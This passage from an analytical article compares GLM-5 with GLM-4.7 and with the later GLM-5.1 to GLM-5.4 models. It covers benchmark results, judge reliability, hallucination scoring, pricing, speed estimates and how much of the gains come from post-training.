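Much of GLM-5's improvement over GLM-4.7 may come from producing projects that run more often. In a build test, all of GLM-5's React and Vue projects ran, compared with 65% of GLM-4.7's React projects and 70% of its Vue projects. If the same build rates apply to the scored tasks, GLM-4.7 met about 76% of the React requirements in the projects that ran, slightly more than GLM-5's 71% overall, though those projects may have been easier. On plain HTML pages, which need no build step, GLM-5 still met 11 percentage points more of the requirements than GLM-4.7.

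The judge seems reliable for single requirements. Zeng and colleagues compared it with human experts on 130 of them and found 94% agreement, with most disagreements about visual quality. It is less reliable for ranking models, so small differences between models mean little. Across eight models, the rank correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.857. That is lower than the 0.905 that would result from swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the experts' ranking.

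Unit tests, rather than the judge, determine the results on the server tasks. GLM-5 leads GLM-4.7 by 6.2 points, which is about five of the 85 tasks. Zeng and colleagues call GLM-5 "significantly ahead", but if the two models had been tested on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be at least as large as the difference itself.

The chained tasks come from real series of code changes. Each task starts from the model's result on the previous one, so an early mistake can break later work. GLM-5 scores nine points higher than GLM-4.7 on these tasks but nine lower than Claude Opus 4.5. Z.ai designed GLM-5 for this type of long work, and the result matches the pattern of unfinished web projects.

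Z.ai also reports improvements in translation, multilingual dialogue, instruction following, factual knowledge and tool calls. Two of the test sets, with 450 and 200 cases, consist of failures reported by users. If GLM-4.7 or its predecessors produced those failures, almost any new model would have an advantage on these tests, because the older models had already failed the cases.

### Fewer wrong answers, but not more right ones

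The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis provides the broadest independent comparison in *GLM-5*. On its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, GLM-5 scored 50 and GLM-4.7 scored 42. GLM-5 was the first open-weight model to reach 50 on that version of the index. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Kimi K2.5 scored 47 at the time, GPT-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.

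GLM-5 also improved on GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on office tasks such as presentations and data analysis. The rating rose from 1,198 to 1,409. On the Elo scale, that 211-point difference means evaluators should prefer GLM-5's work to the earlier model's about 77% of the time.

The most striking change is in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets a model decline to answer. If a is the share of questions answered correctly and h is the hallucination rate, the score is

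100 × (a − h(1 − a))

The hallucination rate h is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model didn't get right. GLM-5 scored −1, compared with −36 for GLM-4.7, and its hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower. Artificial Analysis attributes this to GLM-5 declining to answer more often.

The published figures even suggest that GLM-5 gave fewer correct answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) later measured an accuracy of 24.2% for GLM-5.1. If GLM-5's accuracy was also about 24%, the formula gives the following results for every 100 questions:

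| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28 | 64 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 24 | 25 | 51 |

This is an improvement for many uses, since a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. But the change is more in when the model answers than in what it knows. GLM-5 had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, and VentureBeat (2026) wrote that it led the whole industry in "knowledge reliability". However, its score of −1 means it still gave slightly more wrong answers than right ones.

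In February 2026, GLM-5 was the top open-weight model for both text and code in public arenas, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Its Code Arena rating of 1,449 was two points above Kimi K2.5's, which makes them practically equal. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,567, which implies that voters would prefer GLM-5 over it about a third of the time. These ratings don't measure how much GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7.

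### Price and speed compared with GLM-4.7

At launch, Z.ai charged $1.00 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis listed two other providers with the same input and output prices, and DeepInfra at $0.80 for input and $2.56 for output.

SWE-rebench gives the best price comparison with GLM-4.7. In February, GLM-5 solved four percentage points more of the problems and used 12% fewer tokens, but it cost about twice as much, averaging $0.76 per problem compared with $0.37 for GLM-4.7. Dividing by the success rates gives $1.21 per solved problem for GLM-5 and $0.63 for GLM-4.7.

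Part of the cost difference comes from caching. 79% of GLM-5's tokens came from the cache, compared with 94% of GLM-4.7's. At Z.ai's launch prices, a 94% share would have lowered GLM-5's input cost by about a third. GLM-5 would still have cost roughly 40% more than GLM-4.7, instead of 100% more.

Speed depends on the length of the text. For a single user, a rough estimate is the amount of data the chips read per token. With 8-bit weights, that is about 40 GB for GLM-5 and 32 GB for GLM-4.7, so GLM-5 should be about 20% slower on short texts. On long texts, GLM-4.7 must also read its whole KV cache, while GLM-5 reads only the indexer's keys and the 2,048 selected tokens. With n thousand earlier tokens, the two are equal when

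32 + 0.377n = 40.2 + 0.010n

which gives n ≈ 22. Beyond about 22,000 tokens, GLM-5 should be faster, and at 100,000 it would read 41 GB per token compared with GLM-4.7's 70 GB. The estimate ignores arithmetic and communication between chips. With many users at once, GLM-5's larger number of experts also counts against it, because the chips then read most of them.

GLM-5 also needs fewer tokens than GLM-4.7 to reach an answer. It used about 110 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, against 170 million for GLM-4.7. Even if each token took 25% longer to generate, GLM-5 would finish the index in about a fifth less time.

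### What GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.4 added

The later models make it easier to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The table lists scores on Terminal-Bench, which Z.ai has reported for most of these models, and on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Step | Change in design | Terminal-Bench | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | None | 56.2 to 63.5 (version 2.0) | – |
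| GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 | Fewer indexers, million-token context | 62.0 to 81.0 (version 2.1) | 40 to 51 |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | None | 81.0 to 88.2 (version 2.1) | 53 to 60 |
| GLM-5.3 to GLM-5.4 | Looped layers, image input | – | – |

Index scores are comparable only within a row because Artificial Analysis revised the index between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2. This is why GLM-5.1 scores 40 although GLM-5 scored 50 before the revision.

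GLM-5.1 kept GLM-5's architecture unchanged, so its gains came from further training. According to SemiAnalysis, its CyberGym score rose from 48.3 to 68.7, and its final balance in Vending-Bench 2 rose from $4,432 to $5,634. The CyberGym gain is as large as the one from GLM-4.7 to GLM-5, when the architecture changed and the number of parameters doubled.

Other results barely changed or fell. The GPQA Diamond score went from 86.0 to 86.2, and the score on one mathematics competition fell from 96.9 to 94.0. The Decoder describes GLM-5.1 as strong at coding and weaker at reasoning. Even in coding, GLM-5.1 did no better on the new bugs in SWE-rebench, scoring 62.7% to GLM-5's 62.8%. Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 to keep improving its work over hundreds of rounds, and fixing a single bug may give it little chance to do that.

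GLM-5.2 is harder to compare because its attention and context window changed too. It has the same 744 billion parameters as GLM-5.1 and gained 11 index points, according to an Artificial Analysis announcement reposted on Hacker News. Some of that gain came from longer reasoning. Artificial Analysis counted 43,000 output tokens per task, up from 26,000. Prices stayed at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, so output cost about 65% more per task.

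GLM-5.3 is the best evidence for the effect of post-training. Its model card, *GLM 5.3*, states that the model uses GLM-5.2's base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". Compared with GLM-5.2, its score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, another coding test. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit software flaws, it rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai ran most of these tests, but Artificial Analysis independently measured a rise from 1,508 to 1,769 on the second version of GDPval-AA.

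Post-training alone can therefore produce gains as large as GLM-5's over GLM-4.7, so those gains are weak evidence that the new architecture made the model more capable. The larger base may still have mattered, because the same post-training could work better on a stronger base model. Testing this would require applying GLM-5.3's post-training to the GLM-4.5 base, and Z.ai has published no such experiment.

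GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 as the top open-weight model on the index in August 2026, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It cost $0.68 per task, compared with $0.84 for Kimi K3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in *GLM 5.3* that it has only a third as many parameters as Kimi K3. Newer open-weight models had appeared by December, so GLM-5.3 was probably no longer at the top, but it remained one of the strongest.

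GLM-5.4 can't yet compete in that category because Z.ai launched it without publishing the weights. The company says its looped layers let a model of about 750 billion parameters perform like one with 2 to 3 trillion. *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐* (송, 2026) notes that Z.ai gave figures for this only from a 30-billion-parameter test model.
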